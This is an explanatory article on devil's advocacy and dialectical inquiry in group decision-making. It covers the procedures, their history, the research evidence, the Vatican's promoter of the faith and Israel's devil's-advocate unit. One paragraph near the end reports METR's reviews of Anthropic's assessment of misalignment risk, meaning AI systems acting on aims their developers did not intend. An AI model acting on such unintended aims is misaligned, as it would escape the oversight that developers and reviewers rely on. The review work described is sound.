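# Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry in organizational decision-making

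## What groups do under consensus, devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry

Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry are two procedures for building disagreement into a group's decision. In devil's advocacy, the group appoints a person or subgroup to criticize a proposal, who need not propose an alternative. In dialectical inquiry, part of the group builds a second plan on assumptions opposed to those of the first, the two sides debate, and the whole group then agrees on a set of assumptions and a decision. Management researchers have studied both mainly as aids to strategic planning. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counted 52 studies in the fifty years after Mason's *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning* (1969) started this research. More recently, researchers have used AI systems as the critic.

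Both procedures are meant to stop a group from settling on a plan without examining its assumptions. In this literature, an assumption is a claim that must hold for the plan to succeed, whether or not anyone has stated it. Quaker's failed $1.7 billion purchase of the drinks company Snapple is a well-known case. Rajiv (2014), in *Decision making and the devil's advocate*, recounts that Quaker's former chief executive, William Smithburg, later admitted that nobody inside the company had challenged the deal, the largest acquisition in its history. Rajiv argues that once a chief executive has decided a company is worth buying, everyone else works hard to prove him right. One admission after a failure is thin evidence. It doesn't show whether an internal opponent would have stopped the purchase, or whether successful acquisitions had any more opponents.

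The psychologist Irving Janis gave the best-known account of such failures. He called it groupthink when members of a close-knit group want unanimity so much that they stop appraising the alternatives realistically. One of his nine remedies was to have at least one devil's advocate at every meeting. The evidence for the theory is disputed. *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (Rose, 2011) reviewed 17 case studies, most of which reported signs of groupthink, and 15 experiments, which had mixed results. In the most ambitious experiment, Park put 64 four-person teams through a fifty-minute exercise, tried to measure all 24 variables in Janis's model, and confirmed only two of 23 predictions. Neither kind of study is a very fair test, because many of the case studies began from a known fiasco and many of the experiments used strangers, who were not a cohesive group.

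A group can also choose badly without any pressure to agree, because of how information is distributed among its members. Researchers call a task a hidden profile when members can find the best option only by pooling facts that they hold separately. Suppose three managers must choose between two suppliers. All three know the same two good things about supplier A, and each knows one good thing about supplier B that the others do not. Even if everyone is candid, the group may choose A, because A leads by two points to none when they discuss only the facts they share. If they pooled everything, B would win by three to two.

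### The procedures step by step

The baseline in much of the research is the expert approach. Schwenk's *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* (1984) describes it as the traditional way of making strategic decisions, in which executives rely on analyses and proposals from staff experts. In outline:

1. Advisers study the problem and write one recommended plan.
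2. The decision-makers read the plan or hear the advisers present it. Nobody has the job of opposing it.
3. Questioning lasts as long as the decision-makers care to ask questions.
4. The decision-makers accept, change or reject the plan.

The consensus approach has no appointed opponent either, but every member contributes. Simko (1992), in *An Empirical Investigation of Dialectical Inquiry in Group Problem-Solving Technologies*, printed the instructions for groups of students and managers in a business game, which he had adapted from earlier experiments:

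1. Each member works out a recommendation alone, with the assumptions behind it.
2. Each member presents the recommendation, the assumptions and the supporting facts to the group.
3. The members question and discuss. They should resist pressure that has no logical basis, and they should treat early agreement as suspect until they have checked why each person agrees.
4. Discussion stops when everyone can accept the result as logical and feasible. Nobody has to be completely satisfied with it.
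5. The group writes its final recommendations, assumptions and facts on one form, and every member signs.

This consensus procedure is stricter than an ordinary meeting. A group that actually treated its early agreement as suspect would already be doing part of a devil's advocate's work. In *Comparison of Problem-Solving Technologies*, Chanin and Shapiro (1982) used a much looser comparison in their own business-game study, letting control teams choose any activities in any order. Testing devil's advocacy against no procedure is therefore different from testing it against a disciplined search for consensus, and a study that does one may provide little evidence about the other.

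For devil's advocacy, Chanin and Shapiro used a four-step version modeled on Mason's. Teaching material from The Open University adds detail about the critic's job. Put together, the steps run as follows:

1. A person or subgroup develops a plan and writes it out.
2. The planners present the plan at a management briefing.
3. The critic examines it for inconsistencies, inaccuracies and irrelevant material. The critic may write a report, or may confront the planners in a live session while the decision-makers watch.
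4. Criticism ends with the report or the session. The decision-makers then accept the plan, modify it or develop it again.

The two sources differ on who criticizes. In Chanin and Shapiro's version, management provides the critique, so the critics also help shape the final plan. The Open University allows for an appointed outsider who argues and then leaves the decision to others.

Dialectical inquiry takes more paper and more people. Simko's instructions, which follow those of an influential 1986 experiment by Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, were these:

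1. The group divides into two subgroups.
2. One subgroup writes its recommendations, with all the key assumptions, facts and data that support them. The other subgroup waits.
3. The second subgroup receives the list of assumptions and writes counter-recommendations, using the same data but contrary assumptions.
4. Both subgroups present their cases orally and in writing, and then debate them.
5. The debate stops when both subgroups can accept a single list of assumptions, which may include new ones that came up along the way.
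6. The whole group builds its recommendations on the surviving assumptions and records both.

Chanin and Shapiro ran a faster version with three plans instead of two. Each team had a president and three vice presidents, and each vice president prepared a plan from the same game data under different assumptions. The vice presidents had at most twelve minutes in total to present, and the team had another twelve to discuss the plans, which left about four minutes of open criticism for each. The team then had six minutes to agree on joint assumptions and a decision, and up to 45 minutes to work out the final plan. The Open University's version has a review group alongside the proposal and counter-proposal groups. The senior manager is in the review group and so does not have to argue for either side.

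Simko also devised a variant called dialectical exchange. Both subgroups write plans, but they exchange only their recommendations and withhold their lists of assumptions. Each subgroup then has to argue for the other's plan. After the debate, they reveal the original lists and compare them with the assumptions that came out in the argument.

### One plan under each procedure

Consider an invented chain of garden centers. Its head of marketing proposes to sell plants online and ship them from a new central warehouse, which will cost $400,000. The forecast is 30,000 orders a year at a profit of $9 each, or $270,000 a year, which would pay for the warehouse in about eighteen months. The written plan states three assumptions:

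- Demand: customers will place 30,000 orders a year and pay the delivery fee.
- Survival: plants stay healthy for two days in a parcel carrier's van.
- Price: the carrier will hold its rate for three years.

The survival assumption is false. One order in three will need a $15 replacement, which cuts yearly profit by $150,000 and lengthens the payback period to forty months. Only the head of the nursery knows anything relevant. Last summer she sent a batch of plants to a trade customer by parcel and a third arrived dead, but she has never connected that batch with the plan.

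Under the expert approach, the managing director reads the marketing head's proposal and decides. Nobody consults the nursery head, and the survival assumption goes unchallenged unless the director happens to doubt it.

Under consensus, the nursery head at least has a turn to speak. The dead batch is most likely to come up when members check why each of them agrees. Marketing likes the plan because of demand, finance because of the quick payback, and the nursery head because a central warehouse would free some of her greenhouse space. If somebody then asks her whether the plants will survive the trip, she will tell them about the batch. Otherwise, the group will probably keep discussing demand, because everyone has an opinion on it. All the members can then honestly accept the plan and enter the assumption that the plants will survive on the final form without testing it.

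Now suppose the managing director appoints the head of finance as devil's advocate. A good critic asks for the evidence behind each assumption on the list. Marketing has a customer survey for demand, a draft contract for price and nothing for survival, so the group either hears from the nursery head or pays for a trial shipment. But people tend to criticize what they understand, and the finance head may spend the whole session on the survey's sample and the contract's small print. Marketing then lowers the forecast and gets the rate guaranteed in writing, and the group goes ahead with more confidence and the fatal flaw still in the plan. The critic may also raise survival and then let it drop. Business Standard's *Creating contrarian teams*, an extract from a book on group decisions, argues that an appointed advocate has little to gain from pressing an unpopular argument hard. A skilled attack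 on demand, which is a true assumption, could also lead the group to reject a plan that only needed better packaging.

In dialectical inquiry, the second subgroup receives all three assumptions and has to plan as if each were wrong. If plants do not survive the van, the obvious counterplan is to let customers order online and collect from the nearest shop. The two sides then have to argue about whether plants survive, because the choice between the plans depends on it. A nursery head who has just spent half an hour planning around fragile plants is also much more likely to remember the dead batch. The group can still miss the survival problem. The counterplan might rest mainly on the claim that customers will refuse to pay for delivery, which would bring the debate back to demand. Or the two sides, short of time, might trade concessions, with one giving way on price and the other on survival.

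Another limit is that the second subgroup can reverse only the assumptions it has been given. Suppose the plan also depended on the carrier's willingness to take live plants, and nobody had written that down. Reversing the listed assumptions would not uncover this one. Dialectical exchange might uncover it, because a subgroup that receives only the recommendations has to work out for itself what must be true for them to succeed.

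In every version, exposing the assumption that the plants will survive shipping achieves less than refuting it. Simko notes that dialectical inquiry supposes both sides work from the same data, which may not be true in practice. If nobody in the group has the relevant fact, opposition can show that the plan depends on an open question, but someone must still ship some plants to answer it.

### Where the ideas came from

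Dialectical inquiry grew out of a philosophical question about what makes the result of an inquiry objective. In the working paper *Hegelian Inquiring System*, C. West Churchman (1966), a philosopher and systems theorist at Berkeley, argued that agreement among observers is not enough, because agreement that nothing controls is only a convention. He added that somebody has to observe the observers, and that an inquirer has to be able to see the same object from different points of view. Management researchers took from this work a pattern they attributed to the philosopher Hegel, in which a thesis conflicts with an antithesis and the conflict produces a synthesis that goes beyond both. Simko stresses that, on this view, the antithesis must be the thesis's "deadliest enemy", held with at least as much conviction, so a mild variation on the original plan would not count.

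Mason turned this into a planning method for companies and tried it out in one. He held that a good planning technique should meet two criteria: it should expose the assumptions under a proposed plan so that managers can reconsider them, and it should suggest new and more relevant assumptions for the next round of planning. He argued that existing techniques often failed to meet these criteria. The case for a counterplan rests on the second. A critic can meet the first criterion by showing that plants may die in the van, but the subgroup that proposes collection from the shops also offers another basis for planning.

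Others then developed the method mathematically and practically. Mitroff (1971), in *A Communication Model of Dialectical Inquiring Systems*, modeled it with Bayesian probability, the theory of how to revise beliefs in the light of evidence, and formalized the principle that people come to understand an issue only by witnessing debate on it. *Assumptional Analysis* set out a procedure for surfacing assumptions, analyzing their effect and challenging them. Simko describes related work by Emshoff and Mitroff, in which planners reverse each assumption, return to the data to see whether the reversed version could support a rival strategy, and rate assumptions by how important and how certain they seem. The ratings address one of the weaknesses in the garden-center debate. Survival would rate as very important and very uncertain, so a group that used the ratings would have reason to debate it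 first.

Devil's advocacy takes its name from the Vatican official who argued against candidates for sainthood, and Herbert and Estes made the case for a corporate counterpart in 1977. They were essentially criticizing the expert approach, in which overloaded executives depend on full-time specialists. According to a summary of their article, *Improving Executive Decisions by Formalizing Dissent* (2016), the specialists' analyses can carry more weight than they deserve because the executive has neither the time nor the technical skill to check them. Improper assumptions and gaps can then go unnoticed. By this argument, the people who most need a devil's advocate are those who must approve or reject a finished, expert-looking document.

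### Why organized opposition might help

Several explanations exist for why an appointed opponent or a rival plan should improve a decision. They are easy to confuse, but they lead to different predictions.

People who favor a plan look mostly for reasons to support it, and criticism can prompt them to look for other information. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth goes further in Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018), arguing that dissent leads the majority to seek more information and weigh more alternatives even when the dissenter is wrong. If so, even a mistaken critique should be useful. A baseless attack on the carrier's price, for example, could lead people to read the carrier's terms and discover that it accepts no liability for live plants. However, Nemeth's evidence comes from sincere dissenters, and she regards playing devil's advocate as an attempt to get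 the same effect without the unpleasantness. A challenge can instead lead listeners to produce more arguments for the view they already held, which psychologists call bolstering.

The second hypothesis is that assigning someone to object gives that person permission to do so, since objecting becomes part of the job. Janis listed self-censorship and direct pressure on dissenters among the symptoms of groupthink, and Simko observes that arguing against a plan that top management seems to like can endanger a planning team politically. Assigning the role should help most when members are keeping doubts to themselves, and hardly at all when nobody has doubts. But it also gives everyone else a reason to think that the speaker may not mean the objection. Researchers therefore distinguish assigned dissent, voiced by people given the role, from sincere dissent, voiced by people who hold the view.

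Mason hypothesized that a rival plan makes assumptions visible. When there is only one plan, "plants survive two days in a van" reads like a fact about plants. When a second plan denies it, people can see that it is an assumption somebody chose. If so, dialectical inquiry should do better than devil's advocacy, at least at bringing assumptions to light. The management researchers Cosier and Schwenk, whose argument Simko quotes, expected something closer to the opposite. They argued that two finished plans invite people to pick one, along with its assumptions, while a critique leaves them with a weakened plan and a reason to go back to the data and form their own assumptions. The Open University's material mildly favors Mason's view, because a devil's advocate tends to emphasize the negative and dialectical inquiry may be more balanced.

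The structure of both methods, rather than the opposition, may account for all of their benefit. According to Fjermestad, groups that seek agreement without a set procedure often make worse decisions because a few members dominate, alternatives go unexplored and nobody examines ideas critically. Almost any procedure with forms, deadlines and assigned tasks might fix some of these problems. Chanin and Shapiro's design makes the effects of conflict and structure hard to separate because the two rose together. They classed their dialectical method as highly structured, devil's advocacy as moderately structured and the control condition as low in structure. Each vice president in the dialectical teams also had to prepare a complete plan, which added a good deal of work. The proper comparison is with a highly structured method that involves no opposition. Chanin and Shapiro suggested two for later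 studies, the nominal group technique, in which members write down ideas alone before the group discusses and ranks them, and Delphi, in which experts give and revise anonymous judgments over several rounds.

Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, proposed that devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry work by making better use of individual members' abilities. That would matter a great deal in a hidden profile, where the group has the information it needs but it is scattered among the members. But groups may not need opposition to bring that information out. Collins, in *Improving deliberation*, cites a 1995 study by Stasser and colleagues in which labeling members as experts on particular matters helped to bring out information that the others lacked. In the garden-center case, naming the nursery head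 as the expert on plant health might have brought out as much information as any debate.

### Disagreement about the task and conflict between people

All of these hypotheses concern disagreement about the task, such as whether plants survive the journey or what the carrier will charge. Personal conflict is hostility between the people involved, as when the finance head says that marketing always hides the bad news. Disagreement about the task easily becomes personal, particularly when someone has to listen to a colleague criticize their plan. Assigned roles are attractive partly because they are supposed to keep the two separate, since nobody needs to take offense at a critic who is only taking a turn in the role.

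How well dialectical inquiry works may depend on what organizers tell people the argument is for, and the literature contains contradictory instructions. Simko's told each side to try to win the debate. Yet he also quotes Mitroff and Emshoff, who wrote in 1979 that each side should show why it saw the situation as it did, rather than try to convince the other, so that both would recognize their "givens" as things they had taken for granted. Two groups could follow the same six steps and end up in very different moods, depending on which instruction they received.

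The mood matters because the people who argue about a plan often have to carry it out together. Many studies therefore measure both decision quality and acceptance. Decision quality is how good the decision is by the study's own standard, which may be judges' ratings, the results of a game or a known right answer. Acceptance is how far the members endorse the decision and are willing to carry it out. A procedure could improve quality but reduce acceptance. For example, a garden-center chain that found the flaw in its delivery plan would still need its heads of marketing and finance to run the replacement.

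## Field evidence from companies, governments and other institutions

The first evidence for dialectical inquiry came from managers working on their own company's strategy. Mason tried the method on the planning problem of RMK Abrasives, and for the next decade the method's supporters relied mostly on similar field cases. In such cases, the participants know the business and have careers at stake, and an observer can watch what happens after somebody raises an objection. But a company makes each decision only once, so researchers cannot see what the same managers would have decided without the debate. A case can therefore show how people use or ignore a challenge, but not how often challenges improve decisions.

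### Mason's company study and the surfacing of assumptions

In Mason's version of dialectical inquiry, the managers who have to decide listen to the debate and form their own view. *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning* calls the work at RMK a "field study/experiment" and cites it as evidence that the method can reveal assumptions. This is the first of Mason's two criteria for a planning technique, and success at RMK was measured by it rather than by later sales of the company's abrasives.

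The measure is reasonable, since a manager who can name an assumption he hadn't noticed before the debate has learned something, and he could hardly have corrected it without noticing it. But a list of newly noticed assumptions doesn't show which of them were false, or whether anyone acted on them. Mason was also testing a method he had invented himself, in a single company, with no comparable company that planned without it.

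During the 1970s Mitroff, Emshoff, Kilmann and others expanded Mason's debate into a longer procedure, usually called strategic assumption surfacing and testing. *Assumptional Analysis* presents it as a more systematic form of what Churchman and Mason had proposed. Organizers first sort managers into small groups, so that people within a group think alike and the groups differ from one another as much as possible. Each group takes a strategy, lists its stakeholders (everyone who can affect the strategy or will feel its effects), and works out what the group must be assuming about each one for the strategy to make sense. The groups rate these assumptions for importance and certainty, then meet to defend the ones they most depend on and negotiate a common list. Any assumption they still cannot agree on becomes a question for research.

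*On Strategic Assumption-Making* (Mitroff and Emshoff, 1979) proposed this approach for "ill-structured" problems, in which people disagree about both what the problem is and how to solve it, and illustrated it with one actual case. The best-known application, which Mason and Mitroff retold in their 1981 book *Challenging Strategic Planning Assumptions*, was at a drug company that had to price a product facing cheaper generic competition. Groups of managers backed different prices without realizing that their disagreement came from different assumptions about physicians. In particular, they disagreed about whether doctors pay much attention to cost when writing prescriptions, which a company can find out by studying them.

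The drug company case illustrates the procedure's purpose well, but it is weaker evidence that the procedure works. Consultants choose which of their cases to write up, and debates that produced nothing useful make poor illustrations. Government cases have the same problem. In 1977, Mitroff, Barabba and Kilmann published a case study of similar techniques at the US Census Bureau, where Barabba had been director. A former director can explain why the bureau tried the techniques and how its staff responded, but he is not a neutral judge of whether its plans improved.

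Leadership may also explain the good results. Fjermestad points out that the case and field studies involved practicing managers whose leaders clearly took part, while most of the experiments used students and had no such leadership. A chief executive who hires a consultant and sets aside several days to debate assumptions has already shown her managers that she wants to hear doubts. They might have voiced those doubts at any meeting called for that purpose, with or without a counterplan.

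### Did the rival plan do the work?

By the late 1970s, researchers who preferred experiments had begun to question the case studies. Cosier, Ruble and Aplin (1978), in *An Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Dialectical Inquiry Systems*, observed that participants in the few field studies generally reacted positively, but that the studies had not shown better plans or performance. People often enjoy a well-run debate, and can do so even if it doesn't change the plan.

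In 1981 Cosier made a more specific objection in an article subtitled "A Case of Premature Acceptance?" He granted that several field studies supported dialectical inquiry, but they could not show that the rival plan was necessary. Managers who went through the procedure got an outsider's attention, a written list of their assumptions, criticism of those assumptions, a rival plan, and time to argue. The criticism might have produced all of the benefit. None of the cases tested this by leaving out the rival plan and keeping everything else. Cosier added that other findings suggested devil's advocacy might be superior.

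Mitroff and Mason replied in the same issue of the *Academy of Management Review* with *The Metaphysics of Policy and Planning*. Cosier answered them in *Further Thoughts on Dialectical Inquiry* (1981). According to Cosier, they held that policy and planning are largely metaphysical and that traditional scientific experiments cannot test them. They concluded that the controlled experiments had not put the dialectical approach into practice properly. Cosier maintained that planning research needed controlled experiments and complained about the failure to accept unfavorable evidence.

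Mitroff and Mason's objection to the experiments is reasonable. Giving one person a written plan and counterplan leaves out the debate between committed opponents and the negotiation over which assumptions to keep. If the method depends on these, an experiment without them does not test it. Their broader metaphysical claim is harder to accept. If experiments cannot evaluate planning because every real problem is unique and nobody can say objectively which plan was better, then the RMK and drug company cases cannot show that dialectical inquiry improved a plan either.

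In *A critical view of dialectical inquiry as a tool in strategic planning*, Cosier and Aplin (1980) randomly assigned 32 planners from the United Way of America, a federation of charities, to dialectical inquiry or one of three other planning conditions. All of them wrote a planning report on the same case, and the reports from the dialectical inquiry condition were generally of lower quality. Because the participants were professional planners, the result could not be attributed to students' inexperience. But each condition averaged only eight planners, and they worked on a supplied case instead of their own organization's future. Mitroff and Mason could still argue that the study had left out the kind of problem they designed the method for.

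A separate argument for the rival plan does not depend on either kind of evidence. In the conceptual paper *Devil's Advocacy Within Organisations*, the economist David Ellerman (2025) bases it on opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative given up when making a choice. He argues that evaluating plan A means comparing it with the best available plan B, which the sponsors of plan A usually have no wish to design. Criticism can show that a plan has faults, but every plan has some. In the garden-center example, even a devastating attack on shipping would not show the managing director whether collection from the shops is worth $400,000. This is a good reason for somebody to develop an alternative at some stage, but it does not show that the alternative has to reverse the first plan's assumptions or that the two plans' supporters have to debate each other.

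### The Vatican's promoter of the faith

Some institutions have made criticism a permanent office. Devil's advocacy takes its name from one in the Catholic Church, whose development Gray (2015) traces in *The Evolution of the Promoter of the Faith in Causes of Beatification*, a thesis in canon law. In the thirteenth century the Church began to examine proposed saints through a contest between two parties before an impartial judge. In 1631 Pope Urban VIII named Antonio Cerri the first permanent promoter of the faith, the official later called the devil's advocate.

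Under the 1917 code of canon law, the promoter made sure that investigators followed the rules and gathered all the useful evidence about a candidate. He also set out his objections in writing, and the candidate's side had to respond. Both the objections and the responses went into each of the three files that officials studied during a case. Most corporate devil's advocates have no such procedure to rely on, so a chief executive can thank her critic and move on without leaving an unanswered objection on file, as a Vatican official would have. The promoter was also playing a role less than his nickname implies. The encyclopedia article *Devil's Advocate* explains that he was really the advocate of the Church, so he represented a client with a real interest in avoiding a mistake.

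John Paul II changed the system in 1983. Denver Catholic's *John Paul II's saints—and us* describes how an academic and historical process, in which the key document is a biography of the candidate, replaced a 350-year-old adversarial trial. The office of devil's advocate survived, although popular accounts often say the pope abolished it. According to Gray, the law stopped explicitly requiring the promoter to oppose the case. A historical expert called the relator now directs the preparation of the file, and a separate promoter of justice watches over the local inquiry.

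Later rules restored some of what the reform had removed. Regulations from 2000 allowed the promoter to take part in medical consultations about an alleged miracle. They also let him ask the candidate's representative, through the relator, to clarify points before the theologians met. Gray calls this exchange a limited contest between opposing parties, because it is optional and stays out of the printed file. The promoter of justice appears 33 times in a 2007 instruction on local inquiries, compared with four times in the 1983 norms. Gray thinks the adversarial principle remains useful for careful examination, though he also sees advantages in modern historical methods.

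The number of new saints rose steeply under John Paul II. Christianity Today counted 476 canonizations by 2003, against 98 under all the other popes of the twentieth century. This rise can't be attributed to the weakening of the devil's advocate alone. The same reform reduced the number of required miracles from four to two, according to National Catholic Register's *John Paul the Saint-Maker*, and the pope clearly wanted more saints, from more parts of the world.

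Group canonizations also account for much of the total. The Vatican's *List of Saints proclaimed during the Pontificate of John Paul II* includes 103 Korean martyrs in 1984, Lawrence Ruiz with fifteen companions in 1987, and 117 martyrs of Vietnam in 1988. These 236 people are about half of the 476. Earlier popes had beatified all the Korean and Vietnamese martyrs by 1968, so those candidates had passed an important stage of scrutiny while the promoter still had his full adversarial role.

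Even if the weaker promoter caused the entire rise in canonizations, that would not show that decisions had become worse, because a strict critic delays some worthy candidates as well as keeping out some unworthy ones. The Vatican's history is more useful as an example of how an institution can weaken a critic without dismissing him. The reformers kept the promoter but removed his duty to object and his guaranteed place in the file.

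### The Israeli devil's-advocate unit

In October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel by surprise. The Agranat Commission investigated the failure, and on its recommendation the Israeli army set up a devil's-advocate unit to analyze competing hypotheses, according to The Cipher Brief. The unit, part of military intelligence, is known as Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite seems more likely." Its job is to question the assessments and basic beliefs of the rest of the organization.

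In the weeks before Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, the head of the Israeli military's devil's advocate unit disputed four times the prevailing belief that Hamas, which ruled the Gaza Strip, was deterred and wanted quiet. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays the details from a report by Israel's Channel 12. The unit's head sent written arguments to decision-makers across the military and the political leadership on September 21 and September 26. He also spoke at military intelligence's annual strategic assessment session on September 26, and made the case again the next day in a weekly debate before the head of military intelligence. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because the strategic situation was turning against it. Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving toward normal relations, and the Palestinian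 Authority, Hamas's rival, was showing signs of recovery.

This account comes from a letter the officer wrote on December 3, nearly two months after the attack, when he had good reason to emphasize how clearly he had warned. However, a claim about dated notes with many recipients would be easy to disprove, and The Cipher Brief also reports that the unit's chief wrote two assessments that September. It's therefore reasonable to accept that he issued the warnings. Much less is public about what the recipients thought of them, and leaked material about the intelligence failure may be selective.

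According to reports, the unit warned that Hamas would act soon and explained why it might, but did not give a date or describe a mass assault across the border. Even a fully persuaded commander would have had to decide how many troops to move and for how long. So the failure to prevent the attack does not prove that everyone ignored the unit. Some readers may have found its argument plausible but seen nothing in it to act on.

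More specific signs appeared on the night before the attack, and officers explained them away. Israel Hayom (2026) describes a consultation that night in which the head of Southern Command reviewed both the suspicious and the reassuring signs from Gaza. He said everyone he had spoken to in military intelligence and the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, agreed that an attack in the coming hours was very unlikely. A later military intelligence investigation found that officers had interpreted Hamas's unusual behavior as a response to an exercise or as preparation for an Israeli move. Both interpretations allowed them to keep assuming that Hamas did not want a war. The consultation also seems to illustrate the weak point of the consensus approach, which is that agreement among several people looks like independent confirmation even when they all share one premise.

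Sincere dissent did no better than the devil's-advocate unit. A report by the Institute for Defense Analyses in the United States quotes an email that a sergeant in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, sent to senior intelligence officers in late September or early October. She warned that Hamas's attack plan was "no longer a plan only on paper" and that the time had come to alert the nation. A lieutenant colonel responded to her warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me." Because at least one officer also resisted a sergeant who was not playing a role, it is hard to blame the resistance to the devil's-advocate unit on its artificial character.

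Writers on the failure disagree about where that resistance came from. The Cipher Brief blames both the leaders, who held their belief about Hamas as an article of faith, and the institution, which had let the devil's-advocate unit shrink to a handful of staff and had no other effective way of questioning assumptions. Stein (2024) argues that psychological and organizational explanations also need to take into account political leaders' worldviews and the priorities that follow from them. If Stein is right, a better-staffed unit would still have been arguing against the government's general view of the region. Wyss (2024), in *The October 7 Attack*, lists several alleged facts that later proved controversial, dubious or false, including the early assessment that Israeli intelligence had no warnings at all. The army published the findings of its internal review in February 2025, but Hoover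 Institution (2025) considered this only a preliminary step in learning the lessons.

A permanent critic's warnings also carry little information if it objects most of the time, and more staff would not solve that problem. Suppose commanders put the chance of an attack in the next month at 1 percent. A unit assigned to dispute reassuring assessments might warn in 90 percent of the months that precede an attack, but also in 80 percent of quiet months. Its warning should raise the commanders' estimate only to about 1.1 percent. A warning from an ordinary analyst who warns before half of all attacks, but in just 2 percent of quiet months, should raise it to about 20 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show that discounting a professional contrarian's warnings can be reasonable. Ignoring the unit's reasons would still be a mistake, because the strength of the argument about Saudi Arabia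 did not depend on who made it. The officer's letter also suggests that he believed what he wrote, which the recipients would have had difficulty telling from his job title.

To judge the unit's overall value, an investigator would need all its memos, including the warnings of wars that never came. The September notes are famous because an attack followed. One correct warning cannot establish whether the unit was usually right, or whether it improved less prominent decisions that no journalist had reason to investigate.

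### Tame dissenters and real advocates

In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), the political scientist Alexander George examined how American presidents' advisory systems go wrong. Sometimes no adviser speaks for an unpopular option, and sometimes the only people who have evaluated a plan's key assumptions are those who want the plan adopted. George explained how a president can appoint a devil's advocate to fix these problems and gain nothing from it. The president can let a tame dissenter speak at every meeting and feel afterward that he has heard the other side, and the dissenter's colleagues can feel the same. The ritual may then be worse than having no dissenter, because it gives everyone more confidence in a decision that nobody has reconsidered.

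The standard example is George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, who argued against escalating the Vietnam War under President Lyndon Johnson. James Thomson, a former official, wrote in 1968 that the administration had made Ball its in-house devil's advocate. According to Thomson, it asked Ball to state his objections from time to time, everyone felt better for it, and the escalation continued. Ball, whose objections were sincere, rejected this description. In his memoir, *The Past Has Another Pattern* (1982), he explained that Johnson used the label so that outsiders who heard of his opposition would not take it as a sign of a split. His case suggests that a leader can make sincere dissent look assigned just by calling it devil's advocacy.

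Ellerman, drawing partly on Janis, describes the domesticated advocate as one who keeps his alternatives within the group's unspoken assumptions and never takes the argument outside the group. He also warns that once an organization has an official critic, the rest of the staff may feel that criticism is no longer their job. His remedies include rotating the role, so that no one gets a reputation as a naysayer, and asking known supporters of one position to argue for the other. He thinks an official critic can also help by collecting objections from people who are too exposed to raise them alone. Ellerman bases these arguments on experience and other writers' work, and does not test them.

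George's own solution was multiple advocacy, in which several advisers who actually favor different policies argue for them in front of the leader. The advocates need roughly comparable resources, including information, analytical staff, skill in argument and standing with the president. The president has to take part, and there must be enough time for a real exchange. George also wanted a neutral manager of the process, whom he called a custodian, to help the weaker advocates and bring in new ones when nobody was defending a serious option. The Israeli unit fell far short of the requirement for comparable resources, because it had only a handful of people and faced the settled view of the entire intelligence and defense establishment.

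Multiple advocacy uses disagreements that already exist, so it works poorly when every powerful adviser accepts the same assumption, as the Israeli case also shows. If the military, the security service and the ministers all believe that an enemy wants quiet, giving them comparable resources will only let them argue about details on equal terms. A custodian could then search the lower ranks for someone like the sergeant in Unit 8200, but if the search finds nobody, the leader must again ask someone to argue a position that no one holds. Real advocates also represent their departments' interests, and they may settle their differences by trading concessions instead of finding out who is right.

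Outside reviewers can challenge an organization's argument without being assigned a side. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a review of one section of a risk report by the AI company Anthropic. The section argued that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which AI systems act on aims their developers did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." An assigned opponent would have had to argue that the risk was high, whereas the reviewers could accept Anthropic's conclusion and reject much of its argument under their own names. Their freedom was still limited, since they worked only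 from the company's internal report and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it redacted nothing. METR had wider access for a second review in November. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A companion piece, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators considered most informative. They could publish their main conclusions, but readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust.

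## Experiments that gave individuals a written critique or counterplan

Written materials let researchers separate the effect of a critique from that of a counterplan, which Cosier had complained the field cases could not do. A researcher can give one person an expert's advice, a second the same advice with a critique, and a third the same advice with a counterplan, then have each work alone on the same problem. Cosier, Schwenk and their colleagues ran a series of such experiments beginning in the late 1970s. Several used a prediction task that psychologists had developed to study how people learn from imperfect clues.

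### The prediction task

Psychologists call the task multiple-cue probability learning. In the business version, which Chanin and Shapiro describe, participants predict a company's price-earnings ratio, which is the price of a share divided by the earnings per share. They have three figures, or cues, to go on: the current ratio (short-term assets divided by short-term debts), inventory turnover (how fast the company sells its stock) and the ratio of debt to equity. In the usual form of the task, the experimenter fixes the relationship between cues and outcome in advance:

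outcome = (w₁ × cue 1) + (w₂ × cue 2) + (w₃ × cue 3) + error

Each weight, w, is how much the outcome changes when that cue rises by one unit. The error is a random amount that keeps the cues from predicting the outcome perfectly. Participants don't know the weights. They make a prediction, often learn the actual outcome, and go on to the next case.

An expert's advice on such a task is a claim about how much weight each cue should get. Suppose each cue is scored from 1 to 10, with higher scores for healthier companies, and the expert advises weights of 1.2 for liquidity, 0.4 for turnover and 0.4 for debt. The true weights are 0.4, 1.2 and 0.4, so the expert has overrated liquidity and underrated turnover. For a company that scores 9, 3 and 5, the expert's weights give a price-earnings ratio of 14.0 (10.8 + 1.2 + 2.0), while the true weights give 9.2 (3.6 + 3.6 + 2.0). If the error for this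 company is 0.5, the actual ratio is 9.7. A prediction from the true weights would then be off by 0.5, and one from the expert's weights by 4.3.

In this example, a critique would argue that the expert has no good reason to rely so heavily on liquidity, and leave the reader to find better weights. A counterplan would propose different weights and justify them.

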